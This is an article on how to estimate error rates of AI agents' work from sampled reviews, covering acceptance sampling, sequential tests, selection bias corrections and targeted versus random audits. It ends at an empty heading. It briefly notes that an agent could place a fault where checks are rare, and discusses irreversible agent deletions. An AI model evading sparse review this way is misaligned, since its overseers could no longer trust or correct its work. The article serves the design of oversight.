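Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random changes and find nothing wrong. The estimated error rate is zero, and so is the standard error, which would give an interval from zero to zero. Yet an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would produce such a clean sample 37% of the time. A better upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

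upper bound ≈ 3/*n*,

or 0.3% for 1,000 reviews. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Similarly, a company that reports zero severe cases needs to say how many outputs it checked.

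The rule requires a random sample and roughly independent reviews, and it accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from checking a sample instead of every output. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard for auditors of US public companies, distinguishes this sampling risk from nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that an auditor looks at an error and doesn't recognise it. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

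If a fraction *p* of outputs is faulty, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of faults has a 0.136 × *p* chance of finding one in each check. After 1,000 clean reviews, the upper bound on the fault rate is then 3 ÷ (1,000 × 0.136), or about 2.2%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if the reviewer caught every fault. If the catch rate were 5%, the bound would be 6%. A company that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate therefore can't calculate a bound from their clean record.

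The same arithmetic limits what safety tests of AI models can show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. A model that passes every one could still give harmful answers to almost 0.6% of such prompts. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift a tester's beliefs. Suppose the tester thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. A clean test can therefore provide strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

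### Many scattered faults or one grave one

If the company reviews a random 1,000 of its 10,000 changes, each fault has a 90% chance of being missed. With 30 faults, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9^30, or 4%, so the reviewers have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If there is only one fault, they have a 10% chance of finding it.

| Share of outputs checked | One fault | Five faults | Thirty faults |
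|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even in the favourable case, the reviewers find only 3 of the 30 faults on average. That is still useful if the faults have a common cause, because the team can fix the cause and search for the rest. If there is only one fault and it is decisive, the company gets no second chance and has to check 95% of the outputs to find it with 95% probability. An agent that could place the fault where checks are rare would lower that probability.

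A few errors are also harder to find in a longer output. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) studied a reviewer who checks five claims at random in each document. If two claims are false, the reviewer misses both 22% of the time in a document of 10 claims and 88% of the time in one of 80. Suppose half of all documents contain no false claims and the rest contain two. A 10-claim document that passes the check then has an 82% chance of containing no false claims, but an 80-claim document has only a 53% chance, barely higher than the 50% before the check. To be 80% sure that a document that passes has no false claims, the reviewer must check 5 of 10 claims or 40 of 80.

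Bańka and Chudziak assembled their documents from claims that already had labels and assumed a reviewer who never makes mistakes, so real reviews would do worse. The problem is also much milder if the number of false claims grows with document length. When a fifth of the claims in every unreliable document were false, a passing verdict on an 80-claim document was still right 76% of the time.

They also show how the stakes affect the amount of checking. If accepting a reliable document is worth *V* and accepting an unreliable one costs *L*, the reviewer should accept only when the document is reliable with probability at least

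*L* ÷ (*V* + *L*).

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, and the reviewer must check 53 of the 80 claims. As the loss grows, the threshold approaches 100% and the required sample approaches all 80 claims.

A random sample is the wrong protection against harm that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's data, a later review of 10% of its actions will probably miss the deletion, and finding it would not bring the data back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess agents' actions while the agents are running, partly because some mistakes are irreversible. Nobody can do this for every action, but a company can list the few kinds it couldn't reverse, such as deleting backups or sending money, require approval before each such action, and use random checks for the rest.

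People may approve such requests without reading them, so it is often safer to make the action reversible. Keeping deleted data for 30 days, for example, leaves time for a slower, more careful check to help.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories faced the same problem with telephone parts. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how to protect a buyer from bad batches with as little inspection as possible. In their method, acceptance sampling, an inspector checks *n* random items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most *c* are faulty. Such plans later became part of military and industrial standards. One family began as wartime tables and became an international standard in 1974 (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Choosing a Sampling Plan*).

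A plan can go wrong in two ways. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. For a large batch with a share *p* of faulty items, the chance of acceptance is

sum of C(*n*, *d*) × *p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *d*) for *d* = 0 to *c*,

where C(*n*, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* items from *n*. The inspector decides which rate counts as good, which counts as bad, and how large each risk may be, and then looks for an *n* and *c* that satisfy both limits.

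*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) works through a plan for batches of 1,000 items. Normal production is 0.45% faulty, and a batch that is 3% faulty should have at most a 10% chance of acceptance. The plan is to check 170 items and accept the batch if no more than two are faulty. The producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a batch of normal quality, is 4.2%. For batches of 1,000 code changes, the plan gives these chances of acceptance.

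| Faulty changes in the batch | Chance of acceptance |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

A graph of these figures is the plan's operating characteristic curve. A batch with ten faults, more than twice the normal rate, still passes about three times in four, so the plan often fails to distinguish it from a normal batch. Smaller samples give flatter curves. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates the curve for a plan that checks 52 items and allows up to three faulty ones. Under that plan, a batch with 3% faulty items passes 93% of the time, and one with 7% passes half the time.

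A stricter rule can require more checks without giving more protection. Checking 75 items and allowing no faults gives the same protection against bad batches, but it rejects 29% of normal ones. Dodge and Romig require a full inspection of every rejected batch, so this plan averages 340 checks per batch, compared with 205 for the plan that allows two faults.

Under that requirement, a company whose agents have an error rate of 3% would see about nine in ten batches fail, and its reviewers would have to read more than 900 of every 1,000 changes. Dodge and Romig found that the cost of full inspection pushed manufacturers to control quality during production instead. A company could similarly send failed batches back to be redone, or stop using the agent for that kind of work until it improves.

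Dodge and Romig assume in their calculations that an inspector "never overlooks a defect". If reviewers notice only half the faults, a batch with 30 faults passes about 52% of the time instead of 9%. Each batch should also come from one source under the same conditions, so a company shouldn't combine two agents' work in one batch. Dodge and Romig also caution that sampling may not suit features vital to a product when inspectors can check every item.

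Financial auditors use a version called discovery sampling, which allows no errors. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, it suits errors the auditor expects to be very rare. The auditor picks the lowest unacceptable error rate and draws a sample large enough that it would probably contain an error at that rate. For 10,000 changes and an unacceptable rate of 1%, just under 300 checks give 95% confidence.

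If one of the 300 changes is faulty, the company can no longer claim a rate below 1%. In the audit table reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, the upper limit rises from 1.0% with no errors in 300 to 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. One error in 500 would bring the limit back to 1.0%, so the company may be tempted to review another 200 changes and hope that they are all sound.

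### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Suppose the company checks more outputs whenever it finds too many faults to clear the agent. It clears the agent after 299 outputs if they contain no faults. Otherwise it continues to 473 outputs and allows one fault in total, then to 628 and allows two, and then to 773 and allows three. Using any one of these rules alone, the company would wrongly clear an agent with a 1% error rate 5% of the time. Using them in turn, it would do so about 11% of the time, because the agent gets four chances to pass.

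*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive will eventually reject even a true hypothesis. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that they are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

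Stopping early can also make an agent look worse than it is. If a team reviews random changes until it finds a fault and reports one divided by the number of reviews as the fault rate, its estimates will average about 11% when the true rate is 3%. The first fault sometimes turns up in the first few reviews, and the very high estimates that result pull up the average.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of reviews beforehand and keep to it. Sequential methods instead account for repeated looks at the results. Abraham Wald published the classic sequential test in 1945, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that it needs far fewer checks on average than a fixed sample. In Wald's test, the tester sets the stopping rule in advance, while newer methods remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop.

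*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the newer methods as a bet against the claim that the tester hopes to refute. Here that claim is that at least 1% of the agent's changes are faulty. The company starts with an imaginary dollar and, because it expects a true rate of about 0.2%, sets the bet as follows:

- After a sound change, it multiplies its money by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008.
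- After a faulty change, it multiplies its money by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2.

If exactly 1% of changes are faulty, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more are faulty, the company loses money on average. In either case, its chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however often it checks its balance. It can therefore stop as soon as it has 20 dollars and conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This takes 373 reviews if all the changes are sound, compared with 299 for a fixed sample, and each fault adds about 200 more. If the company's guess of 0.2% is wrong, the audit can take much longer, but the result is still valid.

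Election officials use this idea in risk-limiting audits, which compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the announced result. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes a test that updates a statistic after each ballot and stops once it exceeds 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. If the statistic never gets that high, officials count every ballot by hand. The audit therefore has at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong result.

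The number of ballots an audit must check depends mainly on the margin. With a simple version of the test, confirming a 55% to 45% win takes about 600 ballots on average, while a 70% to 30% win takes about 40. *RiLACS* (2021) uses the announced vote totals to choose better bets, which lets audits stop significantly earlier.

A company needs a similar fallback for an agent that never passes. If the true error rate is 3%, the imaginary dollar will almost certainly dwindle, and without a limit the reviewers would end up reading every output. The company can run a second bet against the claim that the error rate is acceptable, and withdraw the agent if that bet wins.

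These methods can also work when some outputs are more likely to be reviewed than others. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) adapts them to company accounts. After checking each transaction, the auditor updates an interval for the share of money misstated, and the interval remains valid however many transactions the auditor has checked.

Zhou and colleagues go further and let the auditor choose what to test next based on earlier results. Their method tests whether an AI system falls below a required standard on any sizeable group of cases, and it sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations. A pass shows that the system meets the standard on all such groups only if the auditor would have found a failing group had there been one. The sample also can't show the system's average performance, because the auditor hand-picked the cases.

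## Can reviews that were not picked at random be corrected afterwards?

Most companies that use agents already have reviews of outputs that nobody picked at random. They can often correct the error rate estimated from these reviews if their records show why reviewers checked some outputs and not others. If the choice depended on something the records leave out, the corrected rate can be wrong with no visible sign.

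The 1,000 reviews of 900 routine and 100 complex changes gave an error rate of 2%. The company can calculate that its reviewers opened 11.25% of all routine changes and 5% of all complex ones. Dividing each verdict by the share reviewed for its type gives an error rate of 3%, which is the true rate. An audit with known inclusion probabilities uses the same arithmetic, but here the company estimates the probabilities from which changes its reviewers opened. If it had recorded many features, such as size, author and risk score, it would fit a statistical model to predict each change's chance of review.

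### What the records must contain

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for recovering a single figure. Selection must not depend on the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and every kind of case must have some chance of being selected.

Suppose the reviewers prefer complex changes that are easy to read, and only 5% of those are faulty, compared with 11% of all complex changes. They find 9 faults in the 900 routine changes they review and 5 in the 100 complex ones. Weighting each rate by that type's share of all changes gives an estimate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. The reviewers can't detect the error from this data, because a fair sample would look the same if 5% of all complex changes were faulty.

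Recording readability would help only if reviewers had opened some of the hard-to-read changes, because otherwise there are no verdicts on them to weight. Suppose half of the complex changes are hard to read and 17% of those are faulty. If the reviewers opened 90 readable changes and 10 hard ones, weighting by readability as well gives an estimate of 3% on average. But each hard change they opened then represents 100 hard changes, so one more or one fewer fault among those ten moves the estimate by a percentage point. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant.

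### Two tests of weighting

Doctors confirm some heart conditions only by invasive testing, which they reserve for patients they already suspect of having them. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The models learned from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, taken only from patients who had undergone the invasive test. Given one tested patient who needed the procedure and one who did not, the models ranked the patient who needed it higher 74% to 77% of the time.

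Among untested patients, the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as an imperfect stand-in for missed disease. The models ranked 38% to 48% of pairs correctly, worse than chance. This is probably because doctors who order the test despite a normal-looking ECG have another cause for concern, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore ill unusually often, and a model trained on them can learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

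Schubert and colleagues tried to correct this by weighting, in a simulation where they knew every patient's chance of being tested. That chance depended on the ECG and on a clinical sign missing from the model's inputs. They made 70% of the illness undetectable from the ECG and repeated the experiment ten times, training on 30,000 simulated patients each time.

| Weighting of the tested patients | Pairs of untested patients ranked correctly |
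|---|---:|
| None | 37.8% |
| By the chance of testing, estimated from the ECG | 37.8% |
| By the true chance of testing | 63.8% |

Weighting on the ECG changed how much each kind of ECG counted, but among patients with normal ECGs, those who were tested were still ill unusually often. Weighting by each patient's true chance of being tested solved the problem, but a real hospital wouldn't know those chances. A company that trains a monitor on its past reviews could have the same problem. If engineers open simple-looking changes only after a complaint, many of the simple changes in the training data will be faulty, and the monitor may learn to flag simple work.

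The other test concerns whether an AI model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer. Some studies measure faithfulness only on questions the model answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 1,000 arithmetic tasks given to the language model GLM-5.3. The researchers changed one intermediate value in each task and checked whether the model arrived at the new correct answer. It did for 58.1% of the 515 tasks it had originally solved, but for only 50.7% of all 1,000.

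The solved tasks tended to have fewer steps, so Pan and Pan weighted them by their number of editable steps. When they estimated the chance of a correct answer with a smooth curve, this lowered the 58.1% to 56.4% and removed 23% of the gap. When they estimated it separately for each number of steps, the figure fell to 55.5%, which removed 34% of the gap.

Most of the gap remained because solved tasks usually differed from unsolved ones of the same length. Among eight-step tasks, the model adapted to the changed value in 50% of the solved ones but only 41.5% overall. The number of steps was also a crude measure of difficulty, since the model coped better with changes to 11-step tasks than to tasks with three to eight steps. Pan and Pan counted missing answers as failures, and leaving them out made the gap smaller. They could tell that weighting had failed only because they had also scored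 the 485 unsolved tasks.

### Comparing reviewers who open different amounts

Researchers call this the selective labels problem when human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem for AI systems meant to improve on human decisions. The data come from the decisions these systems would replace.

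Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released. It removes those a model ranks as riskiest until the remaining share matches a stricter judge's release rate, and then compares how many of the remaining defendants and how many of those the stricter judge released failed to return to court. This shows whether the model chooses better than the stricter judge, even if both judges saw things that the records omit.

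Differences between judges can also be used to estimate the overall rate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studied New York City, where judges receive defendants more or less at random within each court and period. If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would therefore match the rate for all defendants. No judge did, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

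The estimate depends on the type of curve fitted. For Black defendants, the estimated misconduct rate was 40.0% with a straight line, 39.4% with a quadratic curve and 43.6% with a more flexible curve. Arnold and colleagues also tested the method on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for everyone, and the estimates were close to the known averages.

A company could do the same if it assigned changes to reviewers at random and let them decide which to open. Suppose three reviewers open 40%, 60% and 80% of their changes and find faults in 5.1%, 4.4% and 3.7% of the ones they open. A straight line through these points gives a fault rate of 3% for a reviewer who opens every change. But reviewers of agents' work usually open far fewer. If they open 5%, 10% and 15% and find fault rates of 12%, 11% and 10%, the line gives an impossible rate of −7%.

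Changes often go to whoever knows that part of the code, so reviewers receive different work. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects which cases are selected but is unrelated to their hidden features. The paper also assumes that a selected case shows its true outcome no matter who selected it. That is reasonable for a missed court date, but a code reviewer also decides whether a change counts as faulty. A reviewer who opens 80% of their changes may report fewer faults just because they read faster. The company could check this by having one colleague reread a random sample of the changes each reviewer opened.

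Decision-makers can also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* compares two hypothetical judges. The first finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while the second finds 55% and 45% liable. If each judged 600 negligent and 400 careful people, the first would find 59% liable overall and the second 51%, even though the first is much less likely to find a careful person liable. Likewise, a reviewer who opens more changes may not open all the ones a more selective colleague would.

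### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman's 1979 selection model tries to estimate the influence of the unrecorded reasons for selection. It has one equation for whether a case is selected and another for its outcome. Both contain recorded features and a random term for everything unrecorded, and the model allows the two random terms to be correlated. If both follow a normal distribution, then for cases with the same recorded features,

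average among selected cases = average among all cases + correlation × standard deviation × *λ*.

The standard deviation is that of the outcome's random term, and *λ* depends only on the chance of selection. *λ* is about 1.75 when that chance is 10%, 0.8 when it is 50% and 0.2 when it is 90%. Suppose reviewers score outputs for quality, the standard deviation is 10 points and the correlation is −0.3 because reviewers tend to open outputs that seem worse. If they open 10% of the outputs, the average score in the reviewed sample is about 5 points too low. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a fault, statisticians use a variant with the same structure.

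The analyst first estimates each case's chance of selection and uses it to calculate *λ*, then adds *λ* to the outcome equation as if it were another recorded feature. The coefficient on *λ* estimates the correlation times the standard deviation, so the analyst can subtract the bias.

The correction needs a variable that affects which outputs get reviewed but not their quality to work reliably. The number of reviewers on duty might work, provided the outputs aren't from harder tasks on days with more reviewers. If the average quality of reviewed outputs rises on days when reviewers open more of them, that suggests they usually pick the bad ones. Without such a variable, the correction relies almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution, which the company can't check for outputs that nobody reviewed.

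### Bounds on what the reviews allow

The company can also calculate the range of error rates compatible with its reviews. The original sample contained 20 faults in 1,000 reviews. If the other 9,000 changes are all sound, the error rate is 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%. If they are all faulty, it is 9,020 ÷ 10,000 = 90.2%. The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds for selectively observed data. They require no assumption about how reviewers chose what to check, but here the range is too wide to be of much use.

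A modest assumption narrows it considerably. The error rate is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × (error rate among unreviewed changes).

If the unreviewed changes are between one and three times as faulty as the reviewed ones, their error rate is between 2% and 6%, and the overall rate is between 2% and 5.6%. The true overall rate of 3% is inside this range because the unreviewed changes are about 1.6 times as faulty as the reviewed ones.

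*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies such limits separately to cases with different recorded features. This would have helped with the readable changes, where weighting gave 1.8%. If the unreviewed changes of each type are one to three times as likely to be faulty as the reviewed ones, the overall rate is between 1.8% and 5.1%. Weighting alone gives the lower figure because it assumes that reviewed and unreviewed changes of the same type are equally likely to be faulty.

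The same approach works for a monitor's catch rate. If reviewers have read only the 400 flagged changes and found 180 faults, the catch rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 100%. If unflagged changes are at most a tenth as likely to be faulty as flagged ones, they contain at most 432 faults, and the catch rate is at least 29%.

The limits are hard to justify because they describe outputs that nobody has checked. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, note that people often choose them without a firm basis and that the resulting bounds can be too loose to be useful. One response is to calculate how bad the unreviewed outputs would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For example, the company's error rate is below 5% unless the unreviewed changes are more than about 2.7 times as likely to be faulty as the reviewed ones.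 Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold the breakdown level, and use it to ask how much unrecorded information would erase an apparent difference in a credit score's accuracy between income groups.

Outcomes recorded for every output can help set the limits. Rambachan and colleagues mention researchers who use applicants' defaults on other credit, such as credit cards, as a stand-in for whether they would have defaulted on a mortgage. A company could similarly compare how often engineers later reverse changes that were reviewed and changes that were not. But reviewers usually get the faults they find fixed, so reviewed changes may be reversed less often even if they were equally faulty to begin with.

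### Testing a correction with a new random sample

A small random sample can test any of these corrections, because it includes outputs that reviewers would normally avoid. It is most informative where the correction is most doubtful. In the readable-changes example, the corrected figure of 1.8% assumes that 5% of the unreviewed complex changes are faulty, but the true share is about 11%. Suppose the company reviews 200 of these changes at random. If 5% were faulty, the reviewers would find about 10 faults on average and would have less than a 5% chance of finding 16 or more. With the true share, they will find about 23 on average and have about a 95% chance of finding at least 16.

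The same 200 reviews spread over all 10,000 changes would be a much weaker test. A corrected rate of 1.8% predicts about 4 faults and the true rate of 3% predicts 6, a difference too small to detect reliably. But a sample of complex changes can't reveal a mistake about routine ones. If the company doesn't know where its correction might fail, it should sample some changes of every type.

The old reviews are still useful even if the correction fails this test. They roughly show which types contain more faults, which helps the company decide how many outputs of each type to check in a new audit. The company can also use them to train an AI judge, then use the new random sample to correct the judge's scores.

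## When is it better to check suspicious cases than a random sample?

Suppose that only 10 of the company's 10,000 changes contain a serious fault, such as a security hole. A random sample of 400 changes would miss all ten about two times in three. If the monitor catches 60% of them, as it does with other faults, six are among the 400 flagged changes. A team that has to find these faults this month should therefore check the flagged changes rather than a random sample.

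Experienced reviewers can also act on unrecorded information, such as a colleague's unease about a project. Such information is often a good reason to check a case, but the lack of a record makes it hard to correct for selection bias in past reviews.

### What pollution inspectors in India knew

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has more plants to watch than its inspectors can visit, so it chooses where to send them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when inspections are assigned at random instead. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of these plants was due one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a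 year. This more than doubled the number of inspections, and the regulator had no say in which of the 481 plants got the extra visits.

The plants complied only slightly better. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random inspections were poorly targeted, because they found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own inspections did. But the experiment had changed both the number of inspections and how plants were chosen. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a model of a regulator that sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They estimated the model's main parameters from the experiment. They found that the regulator targets aggressively, giving half of the plants less than one inspection a year and up to ten to those it expects to be dirtiest. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced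 pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

That factor of three depends on the model, and it refers to cleaner plants, not violations found. But Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so even a weak hunch can beat random selection. In the worked example, reviewing changes on a hunch finds more faults than random review if over 3% of the changes chosen that way are faulty. J-PAL warns that officials may use such discretion for their own ends. The random inspections also gave the researchers a baseline for judging the regulator's choices, which an agency that made only discretionary visits would lack.

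### How targeted checks confirm themselves

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Neighbourhoods around two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that rates of drug use varied little. The algorithm kept choosing areas that were already over-represented in the records. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data, the gap between its forecasts for targeted areas and other areas kept widening.

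*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. They learn nothing about the other area that day.

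If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of the balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting mix, so the police never discover that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the police eventually go only to the area with the 11% rate. In a simulation based on Oakland, the urn started with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the area with the second most. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

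A company can create the same loop with a rule that sounds sensible. Suppose agents A and B make equal numbers of changes, and 3% of A's and 2% of B's are faulty, so A causes 60% of the faults. The company splits its 1,000 monthly reviews equally in the first month, and after that in proportion to the number of faults it found in each agent's changes the month before. The table shows the results if reviews find faults at exactly these rates every month.

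| Month | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Faults found in A | Faults found in B | A's share of faults found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 3 | 692 | 308 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 77% |
| 6 | 884 | 116 | 26.5 | 2.3 | 92% |
| 12 | 989 | 11 | 29.7 | 0.2 | 99% |

The urn moves more slowly because it keeps all the earlier finds, but it ends up in the same place.

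If the company only wants to find faults, it is reasonable to give A nearly all the reviews. A thousand reviews of A find 30 faults, while a 60:40 split finds 26. But the company then stops learning about B. Eleven reviews of B will find no fault about 80% of the time, and if they find none, the rule never gives B another review. If an update later raised B's error rate to 10%, the company would notice only if the faults caused visible trouble.

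Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discovered cases. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the second month of the example, A got 60% of the reviews, so the company would count 40% of A's 18 faults (7.2) and 60% of B's 8 faults (4.8), which restores the 60:40 ratio. It could also keep all its data and divide each count by the number of reviews, which gives fault rates of 3% for A and 2% for B. Horvitz–Thompson weighting uses the same idea.

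In simulations, the correction brought both the urn model's and PredPol's forecasts close to the true ratio, though the forecasts remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime in each area at its true rate, and it doesn't work for an area that nobody visits. Crimes reported by residents enter the records without a patrol, but in the simulations they only weakened the feedback loop. Customers' complaints about an agent would probably have a similar effect.

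### Why the US tax authority keeps both kinds of audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally kept random and targeted audits separate. Its National Research Program draws a stratified random sample of tax returns and examines them almost line by line (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time, and to train a model that scores returns for risk. Its operational audits mostly go to high-scoring returns, look at specific issues and aim to recover money. The IRS doesn't use the results of these audits to train the risk model or estimate underreported income, so past targeting can't affect the model or the estimate.

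Random audits are expensive and burden people who have done nothing wrong. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the IRS cut its random audit sample from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2017. The programme now mixes random and targeted selection. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from subgroups covering all taxpayers, then picked another 2,500 that were likely to produce a large tax change. When a pandemic backlog forced a cut for 2020, the IRS kept the 1,500 random returns and dropped the 2,500 targeted ones.

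IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax gap estimate less certain, especially for particular types of income. They are exploring ways to add data from operational audits, which would require correcting for how the IRS chose which returns to audit.

Random selection also doesn't help examiners find problems they would otherwise miss. The IRS adjusts its estimate for undetected misreporting, which raises the figure for individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO criticised the agency for not investigating the causes. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the programme's usual examiners looked at the same returns and generally identified different potential problems.

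The estimates also go out of date. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest projection, a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, still relies partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. An update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. (The $606 billion is what remains of the gap after late payments and enforcement.) Until the estimate includes newer audits, it can't show whether recent staffing cuts have changed how much tax people pay.

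### One set of audits for both purposes

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could both recover money and measure the tax gap. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, and because they knew the result for every return, they could simulate different rules for choosing which ones to audit. Each year, a rule picked 600 returns from more than 10,000, based on 500 data points from each return. Audit results became available to the rule a year late, so the picks for the first two years were random. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 overlapping subsets of the data.

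Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, is a form of risk-proportional sampling. A model predicts how much money auditing each tax return would recover, and the method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then draws a bin, favouring those with higher predictions, and picks a return from it at random. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours these bins, and another can guarantee every bin a minimum chance of being drawn. All the probabilities are known, so weighting the audit results to account for them gives an unbiased estimate of the average underpayment.

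The table compares this method with simpler rules. Bias and spread are percentages of the true average underpayment. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across the 20 subsets.

| How the 600 audits were picked | Money recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
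| 90% highest, 10% random; model makes the estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower-variance version | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered 3.2 times as much money as random audits, and only 7% less than always auditing the cases with the highest predictions. Its estimates were unbiased by design, but their spread was 1.7 times that of estimates from a random sample, so its 600 audits measured the gap only about as precisely as 215 random ones would.

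An unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 10% for the third rule and 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider the model's estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias is small. They could measure it only because they had the result of every audit.

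The replay also can't show how taxpayers would react to a new way of choosing audits. Always choosing the cases with the highest predictions might recover less money in a larger population. Henderson and colleagues think this method did well here partly because noisy predictions and changing returns led it to select many kinds of case.

### Placing scarce checks on AI agents

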